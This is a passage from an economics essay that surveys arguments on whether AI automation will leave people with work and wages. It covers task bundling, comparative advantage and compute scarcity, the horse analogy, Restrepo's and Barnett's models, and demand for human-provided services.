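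Some simple arithmetic by Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, captures the protection that this gives. They assume that an employer can do without a person only when machines can do every core task in the job, and that machines are equally likely to have learned any task. If machines can do a share β of all tasks, they can do all of a job with n core tasks with probability βⁿ. For jobs with ten core tasks:

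- when machines can do 50% of tasks, they can do about 0.1% of jobs completely
- at 90%, they can do 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%
- at 99%, they can do about 90%

On this arithmetic, most jobs survive until very late and then disappear quickly. But the calculation assumes that whether one task can be automated is independent of whether others can, which isn't true of real jobs. Software that can write one kind of legal document can probably write several others, and a lawyer's tasks have more in common with each other than with a plumber's. If the automatable tasks were all in the same jobs, machines that could do 90% of tasks could do 90% of jobs completely.

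Firms can also regroup tasks. Suppose 1,000 employees each divide their time equally among ten tasks, and machines take over 90% of the tasks at random. About 650 employees would still have at least one task that needs a person, but the remaining work would fill only 100 full-time jobs. A firm that can combine the remaining tasks into new jobs would need 100 people rather than 650, unless lower prices bring in more orders. To keep all 1,000, it would have to sell ten times as much.

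How far firms can do this depends on how closely tasks are linked. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu distinguish weak bundles, where AI can take over a task and leave a narrower job, from strong bundles, where the tasks are worth more when one person does them all. For example, a radiologist who has just studied a scan is well placed to discuss it with the surgeon. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) also cites work by Joshua Gans, who argues that AI can cause firms to regroup tasks even without fully automating any of them, because it changes how hard it is to pass on the background the next person needs.

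Automating some tasks can make jobs broader or narrower. According to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), when AI does several steps in a row, the worker needs only enough skill to check the final result. Broad jobs then become cheaper because the employer no longer has to pay for expertise in every step. But AI also makes it easier to hand work over, which favours narrow jobs. In either case, a firm may need far fewer people than a calculation that treats jobs as fixed bundles of tasks would suggest.

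### Which tasks the machines take

Automation's effect on workers depends on which tasks it removes from their job as well as how many. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that pay depends on whether machines take the expert tasks or the easy ones. They studied 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018, rating a task as more expert if its description used rare words specific to a particular field. Where automation removed easy tasks, the remaining work demanded more skill, so pay rose relative to other occupations and employment fell. Where it removed expert tasks, more people could do the job, so employment rose and pay fell.

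Computers took over mostly basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them the problem-solving. Employment fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, and typical hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation. Computers took over inventory clerks' skilled tasks, such as checking prices, and left them counting and stocking. Employment rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Taxi driving followed the same pattern as inventory work, Thompson told MIT Sloan, because satellite navigation replaced drivers' knowledge of the streets.

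Autor and Thompson admit that Bessen's explanation could also account for what happened to accounting clerks, since firms may simply have had enough bookkeeping. Their results describe how workers move between occupations and don't establish that there will be enough work in total. Inventory clerks' jobs multiplied partly because machines could not yet count goods and stock shelves. If robots can eventually do that too, the lower skill requirement will no longer create jobs.

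### Could AI learn new tasks as fast as people do?

The argument that new tasks will keep people employed has a serious weakness. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people start with an advantage in new, complex tasks, and Growiec objects that this assumes the conclusion. If machines can do a new task as soon as someone invents it, the task creates no demand for labour.

Korinek and Suh give a reason to think that machines could also do new jobs. They treat new jobs as new combinations of old, very small tasks. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI models, was a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. Machines that could do each of these tasks, and combine them, could do the job without any new ability.

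How quickly machines take over new tasks matters as much as whether they can do them. Suppose that each year's new tasks employ 1% of the workforce. If people keep each task for 30 years before machines take it over, about 30% of the workforce will be doing such work at any time. If they keep it for two years, only 2% will be, and those people will have to retrain every two years. Economic history offers little guidance on how long people will keep new tasks. A power loom could only weave, so people had years to establish themselves in a new trade before an inventor built a machine for it. A general-purpose AI model may need only instructions or some further training to take on a new task.

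The higher wages in new work depend on the same delay. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, which summarises research by Autor and three co-authors, attributes these wages to the scarcity of the expertise that new work requires. AI could remove that scarcity early by supplying the expertise.

People still have an advantage over AI in some kinds of work. New tasks often have unclear goals, few examples to copy and no program to score the result, like the office work that AI could not do to Epoch AI's standards. But AI has improved so fast at freelance projects that this advantage might not last long in computer work. It should last longer in new manual tasks.

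Even if AI could do every new task from the start, firms might not use it for all of them. In a later model by Restrepo, computing power can do all valuable work, and the value of human work depends on how scarce computing power is.

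## Whether people keep jobs because computing power is scarce

Even if AI could do every job better than people, there might not be enough AI to do them all. AI models run on chips, the world has a limited number of chips, and a chip being used to diagnose a patient can't be used to design a bridge at the same time. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) builds an argument on this limit in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He accepts that AI may one day beat people at every task, but thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs, many of them much like the jobs of 2024.

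### The doctor and the engineer

Smith relies on comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than others would, even if others do it better. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary will still hire one, because typing would take time he could spend making deals.

In Smith's AI example, a gigaflop of computing power (compute) can provide a one-hour medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. But the same gigaflop could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so using it for medicine would lose $1,000 of value. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 in total, and the doctor keeps her job because the compute is worth more in engineering. Smith adds that pay could be high, because if AI raised income per person to $10 million a year,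 people would readily pay $2,000 to see a doctor.

The venture capitalist needs a secretary only because his own time is limited. Likewise, the doctor's job is safe only if something limits AI that does not also limit people. Compute is such a limit because people don't run on chips, but energy is not, since people need it too. If companies could always turn more energy into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford fuel or food.

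Smith wrote this in 2024, but many readers thought he was promising good jobs whatever happened. When he reposted the essay on his newsletter, Noahpinion, in 2026, he put the condition at the top and called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. Data centres account for more than 7% of US electricity, according to Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, from August 2026. Smith favours limits in the long run but opposes a sudden ban, because he thinks data-centre construction is the main source of US growth.

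### How cheap compute could get

Readers objected that compute would become too cheap for its scarcity to protect jobs. Smith replied that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more AI, so using it for a low-value task will always mean giving up a more valuable use. This may be true, but the doctor's pay depends on how much more valuable that other use is.

Suppose chips become so plentiful that the most valuable engineering work left to do is worth only $500 per gigaflop. A patient can then buy an AI appointment worth $1,000 for $500 and come out $500 ahead. A human doctor who worked for nothing would leave the patient only $200 ahead, so she has no patients at any wage. If the AI instead gives each patient the same $200 worth of care that she does, but sees five patients an hour, it costs $100 per patient, and she can compete by charging less.

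For decades, the price of computation fell quickly. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Phil Trammell offered a pessimistic reading of Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, in which the value of a computation halves every 18 months. Patel pointed out that renting an H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, now costs more than it did three years ago, although better chips are available. He attributed the increase to smarter models, which have made each chip more useful. This fits Smith's account, but three years in the middle of a building boom are weak evidence of a trend.

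According to *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), a fixed stock of chips earns a lasting premium only if buyers want more computing than the chips can supply. A high chip price also doesn't necessarily make it expensive to replace a worker. If better software lets one chip do the work of ten people instead of one, the chip's rent can double while the cost of replacing each person falls by 80%.

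### Mistakes and supervision

In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* (2024), the blogger Steve Newman points out several flaws in Smith's argument. The first concerns quality. Patients won't choose a human surgeon if AI surgeons have a higher success rate, and a delivery company won't hire a human driver if AI drives more safely. Most work also uses up something besides time. Suppose a joiner uses $100 worth of timber an hour and spoils a fifth of it, while a robot spoils none. The joiner has to be $20 an hour cheaper than the robot just to make up for the waste.

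Newman also argues that dealing with people takes effort. An AI may finish many jobs in less time than it takes to explain them to a person, let alone to find the person and agree a price. Scarce compute makes this problem worse. If an AI has to use a tenth of a gigaflop to brief Smith's doctor and check her work, it gives up $200 of engineering, the full value of her appointment.

A commenter on Newman's essay replied that AI would be too expensive for ordinary jobs because its owners would use it to work on fusion power and cure diseases. Like Smith's argument, this reply works only as long as such projects can use all the available compute.

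Newman then asked Smith by email, in *Conversation with Noah Smith*, why someone who cared only about wealth would spend resources on feeding and housing people when the farmland could hold solar panels and the farm robots could clear sites for more chip factories. Smith answered that people keep their comparative advantage if there is no cheap way to turn energy into unlimited compute. If there is one, he said, a government could limit the energy that data centres use, or nationalise natural resources and pay everyone a dividend from them.

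Smith and Newman eventually agreed that, in theory, many people will be poor if AI can replace every human skill, nothing limits AI, and nobody shares out the wealth. Newman does not expect a natural limit. Smith had pointed to Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as a possible limit, but he agreed with Newman that the world could keep building factories anyway.

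### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

Leontief's comparison between workers and horses is a good test of Smith's argument because horses had a comparative advantage too. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an economist's essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles in a day (for example, 5 tons for one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs, while the horse gives up only 5, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

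A farmer with one horse, one tractor and three acres to plough should therefore use the horse to plough one acre, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. If hauling pays 20 cents per ton-mile, the horse adds $2 a day. If its food, stable and care cost $3 a day, the farmer is better off selling it, even though it still has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

Horses kept their work through earlier advances in transport, in the way economists expect people to keep theirs through automation. A horse could pull 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, but demand for transport grew so much that canals did not reduce the total number of horses. Railways cut the number of coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 a day in early 1830 to one in 1833. But goods and passengers also had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled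 between 1851 and 1901. Then engines became able to do almost everything horses did. The US horse population fell 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960.

Cheaper food did not keep horses in work either. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. The essay suggests that stables, vets and farmers' time did not get cheaper as hay did, and Smith also blames the rising value of city land and human time. People might face the same difficulty if AI made food cheap but land and housing expensive.

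In *What About The Horses?*, the writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) thinks that people are in a much better position than horses were. He points out that people can use new tools, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. People also own the AIs and can spend the proceeds on things other people make. Horses owned nothing, and hardly any of the money that tractors saved was spent on things horses could provide.

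Tabarrok also argues that engines replaced horses so thoroughly because they were better at every task by about the same factor, whereas AI might do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists. This difference is less reassuring than the other two, because in the farm example the tractor replaces the horse even though it is ten times as good at hauling and only five times as good at ploughing.

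### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

Smith's argument concerns a world in which compute is scarce, while Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens as compute becomes plentiful. He assumes that AI can do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He counts the energy that machines need for physical work as part of compute.

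Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs more of to keep growing, such as producing energy, growing food and doing science. If the amount of it stops growing, its price rises without limit. Supplementary work is work the economy can grow without, and its price stays within bounds even if the amount of it stays fixed. His examples of this work include crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

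In the long run, AI does some of every kind of bottleneck work. If AI specialised in energy, say, and left science to people, the supply of energy would keep growing while the amount of science stayed the same, so each extra unit of energy would be worth less and less. At some point, it would be more valuable to move some compute into science. People could continue to work as scientists, but alongside AI that could do the same work.

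If all work is bottleneck work, total output eventually becomes:

Y = A × (Q + sum of CEU × H)

Here Q is the total amount of compute, H is the number of workers with each skill, and A is the output that one more unit of compute adds. CEU, short for compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to replace one worker at the task where replacing them takes the most. The formula adds workers to the stock of compute as if each were a small computer. A worker is therefore worth the compute they save:

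wage = A × CEU

Suppose a unit of compute adds $2 of output an hour and so rents for $2 an hour. If it takes 15 units to replace a nurse, the nurse earns $30 an hour. A hospital won't pay more, because it could rent 15 units of compute for that, and if it pays less, a rival will hire the nurse to save on compute. If it takes only one unit to replace a translator, the translator earns $2 an hour for the same reason.

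These wages don't grow as the economy does. If 100 nurses work in an economy with 1,500 units of compute, their work is worth another 1,500 units and they receive half of all income. If compute grows to 148,500 units, they receive 1%, though each still earns $30 an hour. The labour share tends to zero even though everyone has a job and nobody takes a pay cut. The translator, however, keeps working for $2 only because Restrepo's model has no wage floor. In most countries such a job could not exist.

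*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which models how firms combine people and AI, also finds that a worker with exactly the AI's abilities is worth the cost of one machine. People who are good at coordinating others can earn more because they make a whole team of AIs more productive. In one simulation, highly productive workers leave employment as AI improves, while the coordinators keep their jobs but their pay falls.

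### How far away the limit is

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹, a figure based on a 2023 estimate. If replacing a person took as much compute as a brain uses, those computers could have replaced only 1,000 to 100,000 people. Matching 8 billion brains would take 16 to 23 doublings of the world's compute. By these estimates, compute will be scarce for many years, which supports Smith. In the very long run, Restrepo suggests, compute could reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, and all human work would be worth a negligible share of that.

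However, replacing a worker does not require copying a whole brain. A pocket calculator replaces a person at arithmetic with hardly any compute. Fable 5.2 can already produce some freelance projects for less than professionals charge, so estimates based on the brain probably overstate the compute needed to replace many workers.

In *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, the economists Neil Thompson, Danial Lashkari and Omeed Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute can keep growing as he assumes. They note that ordinary microprocessors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. The economists also cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that employing people for some of this work would still be cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automating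 it halved every year.

Evidence in the same reply points the other way. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. Better hardware efficiency was equivalent to only a 45-fold increase. If algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed to do a job, the cost of replacing a worker can keep falling after chips stop improving.

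### Work that is not worth automating

Restrepo finds that people may permanently keep some supplementary work, even though AI could do it. Suppose matching a café singer takes 100 units of compute an hour. At $2 a unit, that would cost $200 an hour, but the singing is worth only $20 an hour to the café. Nobody would use compute for this, so the singer would keep the job.

If wages for singing rose above $200 an hour, cafés would replace the singer with AI. In Restrepo's model, firms leave such work to people because enough people already do it to keep its price below the cost of automation. Wages for supplementary work therefore have the same kind of ceiling as wages for bottleneck work, and they stay below it.

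Restrepo suggests that owners of compute might concentrate on problems such as fusion energy and asteroid defence, leaving much of today's labour market as it is. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, presents this as Restrepo's conclusion, but he calls it an "intriguing possibility". The mathematics does not establish how much work this would leave for people, or whether that work would pay enough to live on.

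### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo proves that total wages in his model never fall below their level before AI. Suppose 1,000 people produced $30,000 an hour before AI and received all of it as wages. Ten of them, with the same mix of skills as the rest, could move to a "no-AGI zone", work as they did before and produce $300 an hour. If employers elsewhere paid those ten less than $300 an hour in total, someone could profit by setting up such a zone and paying them slightly more. Competition should therefore keep their combined pay at $300 an hour or more, and the same reasoning applies to the other 990.

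The result concerns only total pay, so the translators could lose most of theirs if the nurses gained more. Thompson and colleagues add that the result compares a fully automated economy with one that has no automation. Today's economy is already partly automated, and today's wages include gains from the machines people work with. Workers could therefore end up better off than they would be without any computers but worse off than they are now.

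The proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Suppose the ten people need 10 acres, and before AI, $50 of their $300 went on rent. If data-centre companies now offer $500 an hour for those 10 acres, a no-AGI zone cannot pay the rent, so nobody will set one up. The ten workers then have no alternative if their combined wages drop below $250.

Restrepo acknowledges this gap. He expects AI to help by expanding the supply of land and energy, and he shows that wages and rents added together would still rise. In the example, the landowner's $500 is more than the $300 that the workers and the land used to produce together. Restrepo takes comfort in people owning land as well as their labour, but that does not help the ten workers if they are tenants. Thompson and colleagues make the related objection that scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could hold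 back growth whatever AI can do. They also doubt that people would keep receiving the full value of their work if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

### Barnett's argument from fixed land

Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, made land the centre of his case that wages could collapse. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, treats AGIs as additional workers and asks what they do to the value of one more hour of work when land is fixed. His argument uses a standard production function. With exponents chosen for illustration, it is:

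Y = A × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × W^0.1

Here L is labour, K is capital, W is land and A is the level of technology. The exponents are the shares of income that go to labour, capital and land. The wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour:

wage = 0.6 × A × L^−0.4 × K^0.3 × W^0.1

The table gives the effect of multiplying some of the inputs by ten while technology stays the same.

| What grows tenfold | Wage compared with before | Land that an hour's pay can rent |
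|---|---|---|
| Labour | 40% | 10% |
| Labour and capital | 79% | 10% |
| Labour, capital and land | 100% | 100% |

Barnett thinks the first case could occur in the short term, because companies can copy AI software faster than they can build railways and factories. Once investment catches up, the second case applies, and a 26% improvement in technology would be enough to restore the wage.

With these exponents, a fixed supply of land lowers wages only slowly. Without any improvement in technology, labour and capital would have to grow ten-billion-fold before the wage fell to a tenth of its starting level. But the formula assumes that land always receives 10% of income. If land or energy is harder to replace than that implies, its share will rise as it becomes scarcer, and wages will fall sooner.

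The last column of the table is more worrying. When labour grows tenfold on the same land, an hour's pay covers the rent on only a tenth as much land. Better technology does not change this, because it raises wages and rents by the same proportion. People need land for food and housing, so to stay as well fed and housed, they would need technology that produces far more of both per acre.

Barnett accepts that technology could keep wages rising for many years after AGI arrives, but he doubts that it could do so forever, because progress has physical limits. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, he expects the economy to work as it did before the Industrial Revolution, when more people on the same land meant lower wages.

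In that period, when wages fell below what people needed to survive, some died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. But AGIs might need much less energy than a person to do the same work, so their numbers could keep growing, and nothing would stop wages from falling below what a person needs to survive.

Barnett guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence before 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. These are personal estimates, not results of the formula, and they allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer them. He also stresses that low wages need not mean poverty, because people could live on investments, welfare or charity.

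He has since become more definite. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, write that economic theory suggests full automation will make wages collapse, possibly below subsistence, while most people become much better off. They compare humanity's future to the lives of Qatar's citizens, who make up about 6% of the workforce and live well on the work of migrants. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to bring about full automation as soon as possible.

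### Replies to Barnett

Economic theory is less settled than *Life after work* suggests. Trammell and Korinek reviewed research on full automation and concluded that wages could rise or fall, depending on factors such as how important natural resources are and which kinds of technology improve.

Tabarrok disputes Barnett's assumption that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. A perfect substitute would replace the same number of people in every occupation, and even graduates are not perfect substitutes for people without degrees. If AI is much better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others, more AI can let each person produce more, because people and AI can specialise. Tabarrok accepts that this does not guarantee higher pay, since the price of what people make could fall by more than their output rises.

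In an earlier essay from 2025, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, he observes that low-skilled workers' incomes rose a great deal even as population growth, cities and global trade exposed them to competition from millions of people who were better than them at any task. But those competitors cost about as much to feed and house as they did, and their numbers grew slowly. A commenter on the essay pointed out that AI would make human work worthless if it were plentiful and cost less than keeping a person alive.

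Tabarrok describes two ways he could be wrong. Robots might become about as capable as people at every task without making the economy much richer, or people might spend most of their money on virtual goods that only AI can make. He thinks neither is likely.

Trammell finds that full automation reliably lowers wages only if machines are close to perfect substitutes for people and the economy also has decreasing returns to scale, which means that doubling all the workers and machines less than doubles output. Fixed land causes decreasing returns, but Trammell thinks the effect is weak for now because natural resources receive a small share of income. Without decreasing returns, competition from equally good machines could leave wages at almost any level. He also says that Korinek and Suh's calculation that wages would settle at a low level depends on an arbitrary choice about which parameters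 to hold fixed, and that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for that choice.

Trammell also describes a way for wages to fall that has nothing to do with land. Investors can buy either tools for people or machines that work on their own. As the machines improve, tools have to earn a higher return to be worth buying, so investors buy fewer of them, and people with fewer tools produce less. If the owners of tools receive a third of what people produce with them, a common assumption, his formula simplifies to:

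wage is proportional to B / √A

In this formula, A is the productivity of machines that work alone, and B is the productivity of technology that helps people work. If the machines become 100 times as productive while B stays the same, wages fall by 90%. To keep wages steady, B has to grow half as fast as A, so if the machines improve by 10% a year, B has to improve by about 5% a year. In the discussion below the horse essay, its author considers the same kind of model and worries that technology that helps people work will keep improving by only 1 or 2% a year.

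### What comparative advantage guarantees

The theory of comparative advantage comes from Ricardo, who compared England and Portugal. England needs 100 hours of work to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine. Portugal needs 90 and 80, so it can make both with less work. Making one unit of each takes England 220 hours and Portugal 170. If England makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two of wine, and they trade one unit of cloth for one of wine, each still gets one unit of both, but England works only 200 hours and Portugal 160.

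Both countries gain from trade, but the theory does not determine how much each gains. England gains if it gives up less than 1.2 units of cloth for a unit of wine, and Portugal gains if it receives more than about 0.89. If Portugal could insist on 1.19, England would save one hour out of 220. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* makes the same point about AI. Both sides benefit from trade, but if compute becomes cheap enough, human pay falls with it.

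The theory of comparative advantage guarantees that two producers with different relative strengths can both do better by trading than by working alone, assuming each is free to refuse. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that horses never had that choice, and that Portugal would not have had it if England had conquered it. A worker without land or tools is free to refuse a job but could produce very little alone, so almost any wage would leave them better off.

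Comparative advantage therefore gives people something worth selling as long as compute is limited, but they may not be able to sell it for more than the wage floor. If AI worked five times as fast as the doctor in Smith's example and a gigaflop cost $1 an hour, she would still have a comparative advantage in medicine but would earn 20 cents an hour.

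## How many jobs could rest on wanting a human provider

Comparative advantage protects people's pay only while compute is scarce. Some work could also survive because buyers want a person to do it. A robot might play every note of a concert correctly and still disappoint the audience, who came to watch people play. Trammell uses the term "human-intrinsic goods" for goods and services that people value partly because a person provides them. If buyers want enough of them, premise 2 (that the tasks left to people will not occupy everyone at good value) is false however capable machines become.

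In music, people prefer a human provider in some settings but not others. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* points out that self-playing pianos have existed for a century and anyone can put on a live Johnny Cash album, yet bars all over the United States still pay bad bands to perform. Customers there want to see the band. Cinemas, however, stopped hiring musicians once films had recorded sound, because their audiences had only wanted the music.

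### Imas's relational sector

The economist Alex Imas, who works at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, thinks the preference for human providers could support a large part of the economy, which he calls the relational sector in *What will be scarce?* (2026). It includes nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare, hospitality, craft and the arts. He expects AI to make ordinary goods cheap, leaving people with more money, and expects them to spend a growing part of it on services in which a person matters. He claims only that labour's share of income will not fall to zero, not that it will stay at its present level.

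His opening example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive said handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded customers to stay. Only the notes need a person, so the example is better evidence that customers want comfortable cafés than that they want human baristas.

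Imas's forecast relies on income elasticity, the percentage by which purchases of something rise when the buyer's income rises by 1%. If a family's income goes up 10% and it eats out 15% more, its income elasticity for restaurant meals is 1.5. Economists call anything with an elasticity above 1 a luxury and anything below 1 a necessity, even if people enjoy it. Luxuries take up a growing share of the budget as people get richer.

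He also relies on Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of services to become more expensive as other work becomes more productive. Suppose factory workers and barbers both earn $20 an hour. A factory worker makes ten radios an hour and a barber does two haircuts, so labour costs $2 per radio and $10 per haircut. If factory workers learn to make 20 radios an hour and their pay doubles, barbershops have to pay $40 an hour too, or their barbers will leave for the factory. Labour still costs $2 per radio, but it now costs $20 per haircut.

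This is a problem for a government that pays teachers and nurses, but Imas sees it as an advantage because spending then flows to the work that machines do not do. However, the barber in the example got a raise because the factory was competing for workers. If the factory needs no workers, former factory workers will look for jobs as barbers. Haircuts might still become more expensive relative to radios, because radios become so cheap, but barbers' pay would depend on how many haircuts people want and how many barbers compete to provide them.

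### What richer people buy

The best evidence for Imas's forecast comes from past spending. In *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020) used surveys of American households to estimate how spending changes with total budget. The elasticity was 0.37 for farm goods, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services, so a household with a 10% larger budget buys about 12% more services but less than 4% more farm goods. Indian households, though much poorer, showed a similar pattern.

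They then fitted the same kind of demand to 39 countries, with an average of 42 years of data for each, to find out why workers had moved from farms to factories and then to services. People might buy more services because they are richer, or because goods have become cheaper by comparison. Higher income explains 98% of the movement that the model predicts between farming and manufacturing, and at least 73% of that between manufacturing and services. Imas gives the figure as over 75%. Timo Boppart, using only US data, had earlier found that prices and income mattered about equally. Comin and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to his formula, which builds in a growing role for prices.

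These results support the idea that people who save money on goods spend it on something else, but they are much weaker evidence that the money will go to work done by people. "Services" in such data include banking, phone contracts and software as well as nursing. Income elasticities can also change as a country gets richer. In 2000 manufactured goods were a luxury in Tanzania, with an elasticity of 1.15, and a necessity in the Netherlands, at 0.95. The Dutch figure for services was 1.04, so spending on them was growing only slightly faster than income.

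In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, Hubmer (2023) used data on all consumer spending in the United States and found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. On its own, this would raise labour's share of income as the country grows richer. But equipment also became cheaper, and firms used it in place of workers. In his model, the two effects roughly cancelled out until about 1980, after which the effect of cheaper equipment was larger and the labour share fell.

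Imas accepts this and argues only that labour can still matter even if its share falls. He adds that in 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and that the ratio was higher for eating out, entertainment and education.

### Do buyers pay for the person?

In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. The experimenters described each print as made by a person or by an AI, and as either the only copy or one of 500. Imas told Patel that bidders spent real money and that separate groups saw each version, so nobody compared a human print with an AI one. Being the only copy, rather than one of 500, raised the value of human prints by 44% and of AI prints by 21%.

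Imas concludes that people see AI work as something a machine could always make again, whatever the seller promises. In the interview he said the number of copies made no difference to what people would pay for AI prints, which does not match the 21% in his essay, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The 44% is also a premium for uniqueness, so it does not measure how much more people will pay for a human print than for an AI one.

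In an earlier experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group of others would be unable to get it. The product was the same, and the participants were anonymous, so they were not showing off. Imas argues that the desire to have what others lack is never satisfied, so spending on it can keep growing. But a company can limit the supply of machine-made watches as easily as the supply of handmade ones, so this desire creates jobs only if buyers think human work is the best way to get exclusivity.

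Buyers can also be wrong about who did the work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analyses the answers of 11,123 people who looked at pictures, 24 by human artists and 26 made with AI, and guessed which were which. People's favourites tended to be pictures they believed a human had made, but the two pictures most often named as favourites were both made with AI.

Buyers pay the premium for work they believe is human, so a seller who hides the use of AI can collect it without employing an artist. That risk is smallest when customers meet the worker, as in a classroom or restaurant. People may also overstate how much they care whether a person did the work. Abel and Johnson (2025) warn in *Would you read a story written by a machine?* that most research records what people say about human and AI work, which may differ from what they do.

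### Trammell's example

A mild taste for human-intrinsic goods could, in theory, be enough to keep most income flowing to workers. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell demonstrates this with a formula for how well off a person is (u) when they consume K units of machine-made goods and L units of human services:

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of wellbeing and human services only 1, so nobody in this economy needs human services to live well. Each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. One more unit of machine-made goods adds 10e^−K, and one more unit of human services adds e^−L. In a competitive market prices are proportional to these amounts, because otherwise people could do better by buying less of one thing and more of the other. Labour's share of spending is therefore:

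labour share = L·e^−L / (L·e^−L + 10K·e^−K)

People have only so many hours, so L stays at 1 while machines multiply.

| Machine-made goods (K) | Spent on machine-made goods | Spent on human services | Labour's share | Machine-made goods that one unit of human services buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% | 810 |

At K = 10, people have so many machine-made goods that another unit is worth almost nothing to them, but they value a concert as much as they ever did. Workers receive nearly all spending, and an hour's pay for singing buys thousands of times as much as before.

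Human services are also a luxury in this economy. At the prices Trammell calculates for five units of machine-made goods and one of human services per person, someone with less than about 38% of the average budget buys no human services, while a very rich person spends up to five-sixths of their budget on them.

He does not believe the real economy will turn out this way. In the example, human time is the only scarce thing, and machines make only one kind of good, which people soon have enough of.

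### Other things to spend money on

Many things besides human time will stay scarce, such as minerals, beaches, historic objects and uncrowded roads. Rich people who have all the machine-made goods they want could spend their money on a house by the sea rather than live music. Neither human performance nor natural resources dominates the economy today. Mining makes up 1.2% of US output, and arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1%, about half of which goes to workers' pay.

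People may also never have enough of some things that machines provide. If both sides in every lawsuit double their spending on AI lawyers, neither gains an advantage, and each still has a reason to spend more. Armies and advertisers are in the same position. Extra years of life might stay valuable however many a person has already bought. Some people want to own more than their rivals, and because they save instead of spending, they could end up with most of the wealth. If machines can build more machines, these savers' investments would employ nobody.

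Trammell's most persuasive reason is that inventors keep creating new things to buy. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who predicts that once people have enough horses, cheese and yurts, they will spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, people are far richer, but they buy things like cars and phones and still spend almost nothing on singers. He also compares workers to Coca-Cola, whose original drink fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today. Many people still want that exact drink, but rivals kept inventing others. AI could speed up invention, and most of the new products might need no human workers.

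This is also his reply to Imas's point about rich households. The rich have always spent more on human services than the poor of their own time, but the share that society as a whole spends on performers has stayed close to zero as countries became rich. People on ordinary incomes in 2060 may have more money than today's rich and still buy fewer human services, because better machine-made goods will be available.

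Imas answers that performers are the wrong example. A doctor fills in insurance forms and phones drug companies as well as talking to patients. If AI takes over the paperwork and patients will pay more for a human doctor to deliver the diagnosis, the job belongs to the relational sector. On this definition the sector already includes much of health care and education, which have taken a growing share of spending, and Trammell accepts that the history then looks more favourable. But health care spending has also grown for other reasons, including ageing populations and the lack of machines that could do the work. We therefore cannot infer from this growth how much patients would pay for a person once a machine could do the job as well.

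### Human services take up time

Trammell's remaining objection does not depend on money. A concert costs the listener an evening, and the better the other ways of spending an evening become, the less the concert is worth. He changes the formula to include this:

u = (1 − L) × N × (1 − e^−K) + L

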